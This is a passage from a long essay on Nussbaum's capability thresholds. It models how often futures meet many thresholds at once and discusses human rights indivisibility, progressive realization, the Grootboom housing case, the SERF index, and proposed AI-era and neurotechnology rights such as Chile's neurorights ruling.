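Lowering a threshold helps only if futures that miss it tend to miss it narrowly. Suppose instead that in 5% of futures some children get no schooling at all, and in the other 95% the bell curve applies as before. Suppose also that every other item on the list has an independent 5% chance of complete failure.

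With ten thresholds, the schooling threshold has to fall to 5.8 years instead of 7. With fourteen or more, no threshold above zero will work. Even if one day of school were enough, the chance of having no complete failure on any of the fourteen items would be 0.95¹⁴, or 49%. With twenty items it would be 36%, and with a hundred it would be 0.6%.

How well lowering the thresholds works depends greatly on whether these failures happen separately. If there is instead a single 5% chance of a collapse that ruins everything at once, lowering them works almost as well as before. The schooling threshold then needs to be 6.9 years with ten items and 5.0 with a hundred.

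Separate severe failures may be quite common under Nussbaum's standard because it covers every citizen. If a country gives most children twelve years of school but bars the girls of one minority, the number of years it guarantees every child is zero, so it would still fail if the threshold were lowered from ten years to four. Failures to secure political freedoms can be just as severe. A government that jails its critics usually falls so far short of the threshold for free speech that it would also fail a much more lenient one.

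Housing and leisure seem more like the bell curve, since a society can provide slightly less than enough of either. But a society that houses nearly everyone decently may still leave a few people on the street, and lowering the threshold for the size of a home does nothing for them. In such cases, reaching the people left out will raise the odds much more than adjusting the threshold.

### Thresholds that have to stay high

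Some thresholds can't be lowered without defeating their purpose. In *Capabilitarian Sufficiency*, Axelsen and Nielsen defend sufficientarianism, the view that justice requires everyone to have enough, and apply it to capabilities. They divide capabilities into three kinds and argue that what counts as enough depends on the kind.

The first group covers physical needs such as food, shelter and health. A decent level of these is enough, because how well nourished one person is doesn't directly depend on how well nourished her neighbours are. The second covers what people need to direct their own lives, including education and critical thinking. These are partly competitive, because a woman's chance of a job that suits her training depends on how well trained the other applicants are. She may therefore need more schooling when everyone else gets more. The third covers people's standing in society,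 including the vote and freedom from discrimination. Here Axelsen and Nielsen agree with Nussbaum that having enough means having roughly as much as everyone else.

Thresholds are therefore easiest to lower in the first group. A country can't lower the threshold for voting from one vote to three quarters of a vote if some people keep a whole one. It could make every citizen's vote count for less, for instance by moving decisions from parliament to the courts, but this would not make equality any easier to achieve.

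A few fixed thresholds make little difference to the calculation. Suppose three of the ten are fixed, and a future has a 90% chance of meeting each of them. To keep a 50% chance of meeting all ten, the other seven thresholds must be about 1.6 standard deviations below average instead of 1.5. But if seven are fixed at that 90% level, the chance of meeting all seven is only 48%, so lowering the other three cannot raise the overall chance to 50%.

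Leniency about one capability can also make another harder to secure. Axelsen and Nielsen cite the epidemiologist Michael Marmot, who found that people with less autonomy and fewer opportunities to take part in society than their fellow citizens have worse health. In his best-known illustration, life expectancy rises by a year and a half for each mile of a subway ride from central Washington to the suburbs of Montgomery County. People along the route differ in many ways besides status, so this pattern alone is not good evidence that status affects health. But if Marmot is right that it does, a government that tolerates large inequalities in status will find its threshold for health harder to meet.

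### Is any level arbitrary?

Setting a threshold at, say, ten years of schooling faces two objections. The first is that no level has special importance, because a little more of a good thing always helps a little. The second is that even if some level is special, any exact figure, such as ten years rather than nine or eleven, will be arbitrary. *Justice, Thresholds and Claims of Sufficientarianism* (2021) treats these objections separately and defends sufficientarianism against both.

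The first objection is weak for capabilities that bring new abilities at a certain point. If a year of school teaches a girl to read, she can then check a contract, follow the instructions on a medicine bottle and mark a ballot without help. Such a point is much harder to find for leisure. Someone with two hours of free time a day is better off than someone with an hour and a half, but it isn't clear that she can do anything different in kind.

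As for the second objection, a boundary can be vague and still have clear cases on both sides. Two years of school is too little to prepare a child for adult life almost anywhere, and twenty is more than a minimum needs to be. Somebody has to choose a figure between them, much as legislators choose a voting age. Nussbaum accepts this, saying that her approach identifies what matters in drawing the line but does not dictate a "sharp-edged decision", and that ordinary democratic politics has a proper part in drawing it.

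This is a good defence of thresholds in law, where a court needs a definite rule and a slightly different one would work nearly as well. It helps less in estimating how common acceptable futures are. On the bell curve, for an even chance of meeting all ten thresholds, they must be set at 7 years of schooling and equivalent levels of everything else. The next table shows the effect of moving every threshold up or down by half a standard deviation, which is one year of schooling.

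| Schooling threshold | Chance of meeting all 10 | Chance of meeting all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 79% | 63% |
| 7 years | 50% | 25% |
| 8 years | 18% | 3% |

Reasonable people could defend any of these three levels, yet acceptable futures are common at the first and uncommon at the last. With ten thresholds, raising the schooling minimum by a year and the others by equivalent amounts reduces the chance that a future is acceptable more than doubling the length of the list does. Anyone who claims that acceptable futures are rare should therefore show that they are rare across the whole range of defensible thresholds, not only that the list is long.

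### Arneson and "good enough"

In "'Good Enough' Is Not Good Enough", a chapter in the collection *Capabilities Equality*, Richard Arneson reads Nussbaum's theory as making explicit an ideal already implicit in Sen's, that getting everyone to a good enough level of every essential functioning comes before any other goal. A government that followed this ideal would give nearly all its attention to people below the thresholds.

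This problem gets worse as the thresholds get lower. If enough schooling means five years, a government that has provided five years to everybody has finished its work, even if the children of the rich go on to university and nobody else does. Higher thresholds would cover more of what people care about, but they make it less plausible that meeting the thresholds should take priority. It is hard to see why a small improvement for someone who already has nearly ten years of schooling should come before everything else.

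Axelsen and Nielsen report that the philosopher Paula Casal has noticed this difficulty in theories of sufficiency generally. A low threshold, such as basic needs, makes it easy to explain why everyone must reach it but hard to explain why inequalities above it don't matter. A high threshold, such as being content with one's life, has the opposite problem. Axelsen and Nielsen reply that many objectionable inequalities involve somebody having too little. If wealthy donors can buy political influence, for example, other citizens fall below the threshold for an equal say. This reply works well for politics and social standing but less well for health. If rich people lived to 110 in excellent condition while everyone else lived to 80, many of us would find that unfair, even if 80 years were enough and nobody felt humiliated.

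Nussbaum has a simpler answer because she treats her thresholds as necessary for justice but not sufficient, so she needn't defend the government that stops at five years. But if meeting the thresholds is only part of justice, lowering them makes that part smaller, and a future that meets them all may still be seriously unjust.

### Thresholds lowered to stay within reach

A more basic worry is that the calculation gives the wrong kind of reason for lowering a threshold. Suppose a girl leaves school after five years because her family needs her to work. Under a list of ten items with a schooling threshold of seven years, the state owes her two more years. If the legislature then expands the list to a hundred items and lowers the schooling threshold to 5.1 years to keep the overall odds the same, the state owes her only about a month. Her life and what she needs to know haven't changed, so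 it would be absurd to tell her that she has had almost enough education because the list is longer.

If thresholds mark what dignity requires, the length of the list is not by itself a reason to lower them. A shortage of resources is a better reason, though a limited one. If a new item takes money from schools, a government may have to provide less schooling than it would like. Nussbaum believes that a society can usually meet all the thresholds if they are reasonable, which implies that what a society can do has some bearing on where they should be set.

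India's rules for school meals reflect both considerations. The Supreme Court's order specifies how many calories and how much protein a meal must contain, and officials update the figures in light of medical knowledge and what is currently possible. New research on children's growth is a reason to revise one's view of what a child needs, but a poor harvest is at most a reason to change what schools must serve this year. Separate figures for what the child is owed and what the state must deliver now would be clearer. Human rights law does something similar by allowing governments to meet some duties over time.

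Without that separation, the thresholds could fall until they no longer had anything to do with dignity. In earlier work, Axelsen and Nielsen gave the example of Malawi, where the average lifespan was 55 years. They said people who face this clearly have too little, however good their relations with others are. A standard with a threshold of 50 years would count them as having enough. Acceptable futures might then be common, but only because they would include futures where people die early from causes that medicine could prevent.

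### Acceptable futures and near-best futures

Lowering the thresholds makes more futures acceptable without making any more of them near-best. A society gets closer to meeting the thresholds when its worst-off members gain, but whether a future is near-best depends on how it compares with the best feasible one, wherever the thresholds are set. In the model where a future's value is the product of ten random scores, a threshold of about 0.07 on each score would make half of all futures acceptable, but still only about 0.45% would be mostly great.

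Moorhouse and MacAskill claim that the best uses of resources are far better than the rest. In support, they mention a preliminary survey in which over half of respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Memory is a poor measure of intensity, and intensity isn't the same as value. But if the best experiences are so much better, a civilisation of pleasant and varied lives could fall far short of the best feasible future. It could still meet Nussbaum's fourth threshold, which requires, among other things, that people be able to have pleasurable experiences, but not the best possible ones. The argument is about how much better the best outcomes are than other good ones, so it isn't evidence that severe failures are common.

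The choice of target can affect what one ought to do. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a cautious option, which will probably lead to their common-sense utopia, with an ambitious one that offers a good chance of a near-best future and a substantial risk of disaster. Suppose that the common-sense utopia and the near-best future both meet a lenient set of thresholds. On a scale where extinction is 0, the near-best future is 1 and dystopia is −1, the common-sense utopia is worth 0.8 on the bounded view in their illustration but only 0.0001 on the unbounded view.

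| | Cautious option | Ambitious option |
|---|---|---|
| Near-best future | 5% | 70% |
| Common-sense utopia | 90% | 0% |
| Extinction | 5% | 20% |
| Dystopia | 0% | 10% |
| **Chance of an acceptable future** | 95% | 70% |
| **Expected value, bounded view** | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| **Expected value, unbounded view** | 0.05 | 0.60 |

Someone who wants an acceptable future or holds the bounded view should choose the cautious option. On the unbounded view, the ambitious option is about twelve times as good, because a common-sense utopia is worth hardly more than extinction. It is very hard to believe that a world of a hundred billion free and happy people is worth so little. But the chance of an acceptable future is also a poor guide by itself, because dystopia then counts as no worse than extinction.

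## Indivisible human rights and gradual fulfilment

International human rights law sets a long list of minimums but allows for the fact that most states cannot yet meet them all. Two treaties from 1966 contain most of the list. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights covers rights such as free speech, fair trials and the vote, and the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights covers food, housing, health and education. Most of Nussbaum's ten capabilities have a counterpart in one or the other.

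### What "indivisible" can mean

In the World Conference on Human Rights' *Vienna Declaration and Programme of Action* (1993), governments declared that all human rights are "universal, indivisible and interdependent and interrelated". They added that the world must treat these rights "on the same footing, and with the same emphasis". Whelan (2008), in *Untangling the Indivisibility, Interdependency, and Interrelatedness of Human Rights*, traces this language to a dispute around 1950 over whether to put the rights into one treaty or two. Supporters of a single treaty argued that the rights formed a unity. They lost, but the word survived and picked up other meanings. At least three are worth keeping apart:

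- No trading: a state may not improve one right at the expense of another.
- Mutual need: people must have every other right in order to have any one of them.
- Full enjoyment: people can have some rights without others, but they cannot fully enjoy any right until they have them all.

*The Principle of Indivisibility in an Era of Global Democratic Decline* (McAuliffe, 2025) includes the ban on trading one right for another in its account of indivisibility. This is a claim about what governments owe people, so it can't show how often they provide it. Taken literally, the ban is stricter than Nussbaum's view that capabilities are non-fungible, because it would stop a town from closing a few surplus sports grounds to pay for a clinic.

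Not all rights depend on one another. McAuliffe points out that autocracies such as China, Vietnam and Oman have managed to provide social rights, while some democracies have not. If nobody could have one right without the others, any future that failed to provide one would fail to provide them all, and a long list would be no harder to satisfy than a single right.

Those examples do not refute the claim about full enjoyment. A student at an excellent school in a dictatorship is getting an education, but she can't use it to criticise the government in print. A UN conference in Teheran made this kind of claim in 1968, when it said that civil and political rights could not be fully realized without economic, social and cultural ones.

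Interpreting indivisibility this way doesn't make acceptable futures more common. People would fully enjoy the right to education only in futures that secured every other right. As with practical reason and affiliation on Nussbaum's list, there would be fewer separate requirements, but each would be stricter.

### How strongly rights support one another

In *Rethinking Indivisibility* (2008), the philosopher James Nickel gave the best-known criticism of strong claims that rights need one another. He asks how much securing one right helps to secure another. Whelan quotes his warning that this is tedious work. Forty rights have 40 × 39 = 1,560 relations to examine, since one right may support another that doesn't support it. McAuliffe repeats Nickel's example of freedom of religion, which does little to secure fair trials.

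Some support is indispensable and some is merely useful. Nickel (2021), in *Linkage Arguments For and Against Rights*, thinks that free speech and free assembly can't do without rights to a lawyer, a public trial and an appeal, because a government could otherwise silence its critics by jailing them. He thinks free public education helps people take part in politics a great deal, but may not be indispensable. (Wolff and de-Shalit's fertile functionings are a similar idea applied to individual lives.)

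How much one right supports another also depends on how well a state implements them. Nickel imagines a country that introduces a right to free school meals because hungry children learn badly. At first money is short, so only some schools serve meals, on some days and in small portions, and exam results hardly change. Some years later most poor children get enough to eat, and the meals help education significantly. Eventually every poor child is well fed, and spending more on meals doesn't improve education any further.

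So a poorly implemented right gives other rights little support, and Nickel adds that it usually needs less support too. *On the Indivisibility and Interdependence of Basic Rights in Developing Countries* (Minkler and Sweeney, 2011) summarises Nickel's 2008 article as arguing that developing countries will inevitably struggle to implement every right well, which makes it hard to maintain that the whole system of rights is indivisible.

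Implementing rights better can also create conflicts between them. Health and education support each other, but both are expensive and often compete for the same budget. Nickel expects such competition to be more common among fully realised rights because they require more resources. Richer and better-run countries may therefore have both stronger support between rights and stronger competition, and his argument doesn't show which will matter more.

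The philosopher Pablo Gilabert suggested calling two rights indivisible if each is highly useful to the other. Nickel replied in *Indivisibility and Linkage Arguments* that this is only interdependence, and that indivisible rights must be indispensable to each other. The dispute is partly about the word "indivisible", but the difference between useful and indispensable affects how likely a society is to secure every right on a list. A society is more likely to secure rights together if they are useful to each other, but the length of the list becomes irrelevant only if they are indispensable to each other.

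In *The Indivisibility of Human Rights*, Zylberman (2017) argues that anyone committed to one human right is thereby committed to the others. The usual counterexamples, such as a dictator who builds good schools while jailing journalists, don't refute this claim, since the dictator may simply be inconsistent. If Zylberman is right, his argument gives us a reason to require every right on the list, but not to expect that societies will secure them together.

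Minkler and Sweeney answer Nickel by narrowing the claim. The philosopher Henry Shue argued that two kinds of right are basic: security rights, such as freedom from murder and torture, and subsistence rights, such as food, shelter and clean water. He held that each kind is indispensable to the other and to all other rights. The narrower claim leaves out most of the 1,560 relations.

Minkler and Sweeney found a correlation of only 0.15 between developing countries' respect for security rights and their respect for subsistence rights between 1997 and 2005. A correlation that weak would only slightly raise a society's chance of meeting both thresholds. Shue was writing about the full realisation of rights, which few of these countries had achieved, so the finding doesn't refute him. But it suggests that a government's record on torture is a poor guide to whether its people have enough to eat.

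### Duties now and duties later

Article 2(1) of the economic and social covenant requires each state to take steps, "to the maximum of its available resources", towards progressively realizing the rights in full. Progressive realization is therefore a duty to move towards full enjoyment as fast as resources allow. States can easily abuse this standard, and Whelan quotes a writer who called the word "available" the state's "wiggle room".

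The UN committee that monitors the treaty set out to limit this room in *General comment No. 3* (1990). It said that some duties apply at once, whatever a state can afford:

- A state must guarantee the rights without discrimination.
- It must take deliberate, concrete and targeted steps within a reasonably short time of joining the treaty.
- It must keep track of how far people still lack the rights, and plan how to secure them.

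The committee also held that a government must fully justify any deliberate step backwards in light of all the rights in the treaty. Even in a severe recession, it must protect vulnerable people with fairly cheap, targeted programmes. A state's available resources include what it can get from other countries, which have a duty to help.

The rule against discrimination is a threshold of equality, like Nussbaum's threshold for voting. A poor country that can't yet afford ten years of school for everyone may offer six for now, but not six for boys and four for girls.

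The committee added a minimum core, the "minimum essential levels" of each right. If any significant number of people lack essential food, primary health care, basic shelter or the most basic education, the state is presumed to be in breach. The committee thought the treaty would serve little purpose without this core.

The core is a conjunctive standard, since plenty of food doesn't excuse a lack of shelter, but its thresholds are lenient. It is looser than Nussbaum's standard in two ways. The phrase "significant number" seems to allow for a few people going without, and a state can defend itself by showing that it made every effort to meet the core first with all the resources it had. (The Maastricht Guidelines, which experts drew up in 1997, apply the core regardless of resources.) A destitute country can therefore miss the core without violating the treaty, even though its people still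 go hungry.

### A court that declined to fix a core

South Africa's constitution contains a similar promise. Section 26 gives everyone a right of access to adequate housing and requires the state to take reasonable measures, within its available resources, to realise the right progressively. The Constitutional Court had to decide what this meant for people who had nowhere to live.

*The Government of the Republic of South Africa versus Irene Grootboom* (Yacoob, 2000) describes how Irene Grootboom and others became homeless. Grootboom lived with her family and her sister's in a shack of about twenty square metres in Wallacedene, a settlement on the edge of Cape Town. The settlement had no water supply, sewers or refuse collection, and a quarter of its households had no income. Some residents had waited as long as seven years for subsidised housing. In September 1998 a group of them began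 moving onto vacant private land that the authorities had earmarked for low-cost homes. The owner obtained an eviction order. The municipality paid for their removal, which took place in May 1999, at the start of the Cape winter and a day before the agreed date. Bulldozers flattened the shacks, and many people lost everything they owned. The group ended up living under plastic sheeting on a sports field.

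The High Court rejected the argument that section 26 contained a minimum core of shelter. But it ordered the state to house the children along with their parents, because section 28 gives every child a right to shelter without mentioning available resources. It provisionally described the bare minimum as "tents, portable latrines and a regular supply of water". Adults without children would have got nothing. On appeal, the South African Human Rights Commission and a university law centre argued that everyone on the field was entitled to a minimum core.

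The Constitutional Court did not define a minimum core for housing. It thought it lacked the information to do so, partly because people's needs differ so much: some need land, some need land and a house, and some need only a loan. Instead, it asked whether the state's housing programme was reasonable. According to the Dullah Omar Institute's *Government of the Republic of South Africa and Others v Grootboom*, the Court held that a reasonable programme must have short-, medium- and long-term parts. It overturned the order for the children, because the duty to shelter children falls first on those who care for them. But it also found that the state had failed in its duty under section 26. As ESCR-Net notes in its summary of *Grootboom*, the housing programme did not address the needs of people in desperate situations.

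The High Court gave families a definite entitlement but gave childless adults nothing. The Constitutional Court's reasoning covered everyone in desperate need, but it entitled them only to a programme that took account of them, with no guarantee of a tent by a certain date. That is a serious weakness for someone sleeping on a sports field. During the appeal the government offered to relieve the immediate crisis, but four months later the residents had to return to court because the government had not kept its promise.

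The reasonableness test has an advantage over a fixed core because it requires a government to keep going until people have adequate homes. If the fixed core were tents and latrines, a government that had provided them might feel entitled to stop there for years. A court could also combine the two approaches by treating failure to provide a minimum as strong evidence that a programme is unreasonable.

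Courts seldom enforce the duty to make progress toward fulfilling a right, known as progressive realization. According to the SLSA, an association of socio-legal scholars, most cases from other countries and international bodies concern a state's duty not to interfere with a right. Fewer concern the rule against backward steps, and national courts have mostly avoided progressive realization itself.

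### Scoring states against their income

Judging whether a state is moving as fast as it can requires an estimate of what it can afford. Sakiko Fukuda-Parr, Terra Lawson-Remer and Susan Randolph developed the Social and Economic Rights Fulfilment (SERF) Index for this purpose. The Human Rights Measurement Initiative now uses it to measure quality of life, as The Loop's *Does promoting economic and social rights impede or fuel economic growth* explains.

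The index compares a country with a frontier, which is the best result that countries have achieved at the same income per head. A country on the frontier scores 100, and the others get a score based on how far they have come from a floor set near the worst results:

score = 100 × (actual result − floor) / (frontier − floor)

The next table applies the formula to two imaginary countries, using the share of children who are not stunted (too short for their age, usually because of long-term undernourishment) and a floor of 20%.

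| | Income per head | Children not stunted | Frontier at that income | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calder | $2,000 | 60% | 70% | 80 |
| Dunmore | $20,000 | 75% | 95% | 73 |

Dunmore's children are better nourished, but Calder gets the higher score because it has done more with its resources. If Calder's income rose until its frontier reached 80%, but just as many children were still stunted, its score would fall to 67. This fits progressive realization, under which a state with more money owes its people more.

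A country can have a perfect score without meeting the threshold. If Calder reached its frontier, 30% of its children would still be stunted. The frontier also depends on what governments have done, so if every poor country neglected nutrition, their poor results would look like the best achievable. Averaging a state's scores across rights would be a compensatory rule, because a high score for schooling could offset a low one for housing.

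*The indivisibility of human rights*, an article in the Human Rights Law Review, uses the index to test whether progress on one right predicts later progress on another. It covers education, health, housing, food and work from 2007 to 2017. In low-income countries, progress on each right predicted progress on the other in at least four of the ten pairs. In high-income countries, this was true of only one pair, and progress on a few rights predicted declines in others. No social or economic right had a two-way relationship with political rights or civil liberties in either group.

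This seems to contradict Nickel, who expected support to be weaker where states implement rights poorly. The article's explanation is that the benefits diminish, as the first 50 litres of water a day do far more for a person's health than the next 100. But Nickel's school meals example has the same pattern at the top end, where extra food no longer helps education. Perhaps a right gives little support when a state barely implements it, a lot when implementation is moderately good, and little additional support as implementation improves further.

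The test probably understates how much failures cluster, because the scores adjust for income. Poverty can leave a country short of schools, clinics and houses at once, yet it may still score well on all three. The findings also concern prediction, so an unmeasured cause, such as a change of government, could explain some of them.

### Does waiting make a long list easier?

Human rights law asks three different things of a state. Schooling illustrates them:

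| | What the state must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Meet a demanding threshold for every right | Ten years of good schooling for every child |
| Minimum core | Meet a lenient threshold for every right now, or show that it truly can't | Basic primary schooling |
| Duty of progress | Move from the core towards the goal as fast as it can | Add places and teachers every year |

The goal and the core both require a state to meet all their thresholds at once. The duty of progress is about speed, so a state can comply with it while still missing most of the goal's thresholds. Complying is therefore much easier than meeting the goal, but it doesn't make a society acceptable by the goal's standard.

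Whether time solves the problem depends on whether gains last. Suppose a society has an even chance of meeting each threshold today, and the thresholds are independent. Each decade it has an even chance of correcting each remaining shortfall, and it never loses what it has gained. After t decades, its chance of meeting a given threshold is 1 − (½)ᵗ⁺¹.

| Decades from now | Meets all 10 | Meets all 20 |
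|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 6% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 26% | 7% |
| 3 | 52% | 28% |
| 4 | 73% | 53% |
| 5 | 85% | 73% |

The society will almost certainly meet every threshold eventually, whichever list it uses. Doubling the number of thresholds delays this by only about a decade. On these assumptions, requiring many thresholds delays good futures but does not make them rare.

The result changes if societies can lose ground. Suppose each threshold already met also has a 5% chance of being lost each decade. The chance of meeting all ten then levels off at 39%, and of meeting all twenty at 15%. If the chance of losing each one is only 1%, the figure for ten is 82%. So the rule against backward steps may matter more in the long run than the pace of progress. Marcondes Smith (2023) criticises governments that postpone people's rights by cutting services such as health care and promising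 that growth will follow. If the growth doesn't come, people lose what was postponed.

A society may also lose the ability to change course before it reaches the goal. Suppose gains never slip, but at the end of each decade there is a 10% chance that some event permanently locks the society's institutions in place. Its chance of ever meeting all the thresholds drops from nearly 100% to 76% for ten thresholds and 69% for twenty. The chance is lower for twenty because the longer list takes an extra decade, which adds another 10% risk of such an event.

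Lock-in also changes how to judge a shortfall today. A tent and a portable latrine can be defensible in an emergency because the family will later get a house. If they were all the family could ever have, nobody could defend them as progressive realization. A minimum core makes an early lock-in less terrible, since people would at least have food, shelter and some schooling. But the core's thresholds are low because they are meant to be temporary, so a future stuck at that level would be unacceptable by the standard the law aims for.

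The risk of lock-in also affects which rights to secure first. A government might build houses faster if it suspended elections and ignored objections, and the success of some autocracies makes this a serious possibility. But people who lose the vote may not be able to get it back, or to correct the government when it builds the wrong things. The covenant on civil and political rights already requires states to respect its rights immediately, while the covenant on economic, social and cultural rights allows time for housing and health. Critics have often seen this difference as treating social rights as less important. But where a society could get stuck, there is a good reason to insist on political rights from the start, because people need them to keep demanding the rest.

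## Proposals to add capabilities for life with AI

Neither Nussbaum's list nor the human rights treaties of 1966 mention chatbots, online accounts or headsets that record brain activity. Philosophers and lawyers have proposed new capabilities and rights to cover them. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025), which applies Nussbaum's theory to AI, interprets her list as one that people may add to but never shorten, since removing any item would violate human dignity. On that reading, additions make acceptable futures rarer only if they require something that the existing items don't.

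### Is a proposed item really new?

A proposal can do any of three things:

- Add a separate requirement. Some society could meet all ten existing thresholds and still fail this one.
- Spell out an existing item. Every society that meets the ten already meets the proposal, so no more futures become unacceptable.
- Raise an existing threshold. The list still has ten items, but one of them is harder to satisfy.

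Raising an existing threshold can exclude as many futures as adding a new one. Suppose a future has an independent 90% chance of meeting each of ten thresholds, and so a 35% chance of meeting them all. Adding an eleventh threshold with the same odds lowers this to 31%. Raising one of the ten so that the chance of meeting it falls from 90% to 81% has the same effect. It therefore matters much less whether we call a demand a new threshold or a stricter version of an old one than whether the existing thresholds already cover it.

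### Wrongs that leave every minimum intact

In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) use the capability approach to define when an AI system benefits or wrongs someone. They start with all the combinations of functionings a person could choose and keep only those that meet the minimum for every basic capability (Nussbaum's ten, for example) at once. They hold that everyone is entitled to at least one such combination. A poor single parent who can either feed her children or look after them, but not both, has none.

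They then set two conditions that any AI system must satisfy. First, it must not take away a person's last combination that meets every minimum. If she had none, it must at least not reduce her access to basic capabilities further. Second, it must leave her able to live at least as well, by her own considered values, as in any of the lives she had most reason to choose before.

Suppose a woman's children install a device in her home that monitors her and sends them reports. They care most about her safety, but she cares more about her privacy. She may still be above all ten thresholds, but the device has taken away the way of life she valued most, so it violates the condition about her own values. By contrast, an old man who installs software to hang up on scam callers is restricting himself for his own reasons, and London and Heidari think such software can help him.

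They also distinguish trivial benefits from meaningful ones. A speaker that plays music on command saves someone the trouble of finding her phone, which is a trivial benefit for most people. A meal planner might meaningfully benefit someone in the early stages of cognitive decline if it lets her keep shopping and cooking for herself.

This framework adds no items to Nussbaum's list and gives a reason to be cautious about adding any. AI systems can wrong people in many ways, but a wrong doesn't need its own threshold if we can already explain it by the lives it makes unavailable to people.

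### Getting online

Some philosophers would guarantee everyone a minimum level of access to information. Mudd and Bobadilla, in *Towards a Capabilities-Based Conception of Distributive Epistemic Justice*, discuss a version from van den Hoven and Rooksby. It might require basic schooling, fair access to the internet, and public libraries that give priority to poorly served communities. The guarantee would keep people from being shut out of knowledge that others can easily look up.

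Mudd and Bobadilla object that access does little for people who have no real opportunity to use it. A man with a phone and a good signal may still be unable to fill in an online form or tell a government website from a fake one. A minimum for digital capability would therefore have to include competence as well as access.

Sen counts internet access as an important capability for Indians today, but it probably isn't a separate requirement for justice. A country where people can apply for jobs, book doctors and register to vote at a staffed counter could meet all ten thresholds even if some citizens never went online. If it closed the counters, those citizens would need digital access and skills to reach the existing thresholds for health, work and political control. Whether these thresholds require digital capabilities therefore depends on the society, much as the schooling a person needs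 has grown since Adam Smith's day.

Keeping the counters open would also let people choose how to claim their pensions, instead of having to use an app. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025), which also relies on Nussbaum's version of the approach, emphasises that people should be able to choose which resources to use, how, and for what purpose.

London and Heidari warn that companies can exploit this. If job openings move to a few online systems, the firms that run them could demand sensitive personal information in return for access. And even if digital access adds no new capability to the list, one locked account might put someone below several thresholds at once.

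### Being believed, and knowing whom to believe

The philosopher Miranda Fricker (2015) proposes a capability to contribute to what people collectively know and understand in *Epistemic Contribution as a Central Human Capability*. As Mudd and Bobadilla explain, she claims only that this capability belongs on a universal list of capabilities if there is one. It protects people from being believed less than they should be because of a listener's prejudice, and from lacking the concepts they need to make sense of what is happening to them. Fricker's minimum is the level of contribution someone needs for equal standing as a citizen, though people needn't contribute equally, or at all.

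Mudd and Bobadilla think this leaves out half of the problem, because people also need to draw on what others know. They call this "epistemic retrieval", which includes finding information, weighing evidence, comparing views and judging which sources to trust. Without it, people cannot easily tell when someone is misleading them. They also disagree with Fricker's view that nearly everyone develops the underlying abilities in infancy, since millions of children get little schooling. Their minimum is "minimal epistemic agency", and they leave its exact content to public discussion.

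Much of this spells out items already on Nussbaum's list. A doctor who ignores a patient's account of her symptoms because of her accent fails to respect her as an equal, which affiliation already requires. Someone who can't find or judge the relevant facts can't plan her life well, so retrieval is largely part of thought and practical reason. The best candidate for a separate requirement is having the concepts to explain one's own experience. A worker might have friends, a good education and a vote, but be unable to describe what her boss is doing to her because nobody has yet named it.

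Mudd and Bobadilla also expect the public to raise the minimum if some people's abilities to acquire and use knowledge become so much greater than others' that the old minimum loses its value. AI could have this effect if swindlers use it to write more convincing messages, because an education that once protected people from fraud may no longer be enough.

Relying on a single AI system raises a further problem, even if nobody intends to manipulate anyone. Suppose a woman checks three sources, each with an independent 10% chance of being wrong about a yes-or-no question, and goes with the majority. She will be wrong only 2.8% of the time:

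3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

Suppose someone checks three sources that all get their answer from the same AI model. If the model is wrong 10% of the time, she will be too, even if she is as careful as someone whose sources are independent. A threshold for forming beliefs independently would therefore have to require both sources that don't share their errors and the skill to compare them. Someone who has both but always asks the same chatbot still has the capability, at least until she loses the skill. Requiring independent sources would raise the threshold for thought. A government can meet a threshold that only forbids censorship by leaving publishers alone, but it might have to do more to keep independent sources available.

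The works that describe these dangers give little evidence for them. London and Heidari say that some language models encourage people to see them as having feelings, and that users may then reveal sensitive information or follow harmful advice. They do not measure how often this happens, and Mudd and Bobadilla do not measure how AI affects people's beliefs. Even without such figures, we can hold that people are entitled to form their beliefs free from manipulation, but we can't say how likely a future is to miss the threshold.

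### Cognitive liberty

In *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* (2017), Ienca and Andorno argued that devices for reading and altering brain activity call for new rights. A little of what people feared was already possible. In a 2007 experiment, researchers scanned the brains of people who had secretly decided to add or subtract two numbers, and identified their choice with 70% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. In 2015, another group identified 45 volunteers with 94% accuracy from their brain responses to acronyms such as FBI and DVD.

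One of the proposed rights is cognitive liberty, which the legal scholar Bublitz defines to include both the freedom to change one's own mental states with neurotechnology and the freedom to refuse such changes. Ienca and Andorno concentrate on the freedom to refuse, which protects people from coercion by governments, employers and others. Its minimum is that nobody has to undergo such changes against their will.

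Ienca and Andorno argue that cognitive liberty cannot be reduced to existing rights because every other freedom depends on it. This dependence seems to support the opposite conclusion, since any society that fully secures the other freedoms must already have secured cognitive liberty, and naming it excludes no additional futures. The freedom to refuse neurotechnology does seem to make explicit what bodily integrity and practical reason already require. The freedom to use it adds a requirement, because a country that banned healthy people from buying brain stimulators could still meet all ten of Nussbaum's thresholds.

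The proposed right to mental integrity would apply when someone manipulates a person's neural signals directly, without permission, and harms her. A hacker who took over a brain-controlled wheelchair would violate it. Nussbaum's thresholds for health and bodily integrity already cover most such cases. The right wouldn't cover a chatbot that talks someone into a harmful decision, since the chatbot doesn't act directly on her neural signals.

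### Neurorights in Chile and at UNESCO

Chile's legislators amended the constitution in 2021 to require special legal protection for people's brain activity and any information "derived from" it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had helped propose the amendment, then sued Emotiv, an American company that sells a headset for recording brain activity. According to Cornejo-Plaza, Cippitani and Pasquino, in *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity*, he could not export his own recordings without a paid account, and he complained that the company kept users' data for research after they closed their accounts. Emotiv replied that he had consented and that its research data were anonymous.

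In August 2023 the Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete his data. The news site Context reports that the decision was unanimous. Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* explains that the Court found violations of his mental integrity and privacy.

Girardi may not have needed a new right to win. Some commentators think ordinary privacy and data-protection law could have supported much of the result. Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues say the Court could have interpreted existing law as giving brain data the same special protection as sensitive personal data. But they doubt that such law is adequate in general, partly because researchers may later be able to extract far more information from old recordings than anyone can today.

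The Court also did not fully explain how the law should treat the mental performance scores that Emotiv's software produces from users' brain signals. Because Emotiv did not market the headset for diagnosis or treatment, Chile's public health authority decided in 2024 that it was not a medical device and so fell outside the authority's usual jurisdiction. As of April 2026, the Chamber of Deputies was still considering a bill with more detailed rules.

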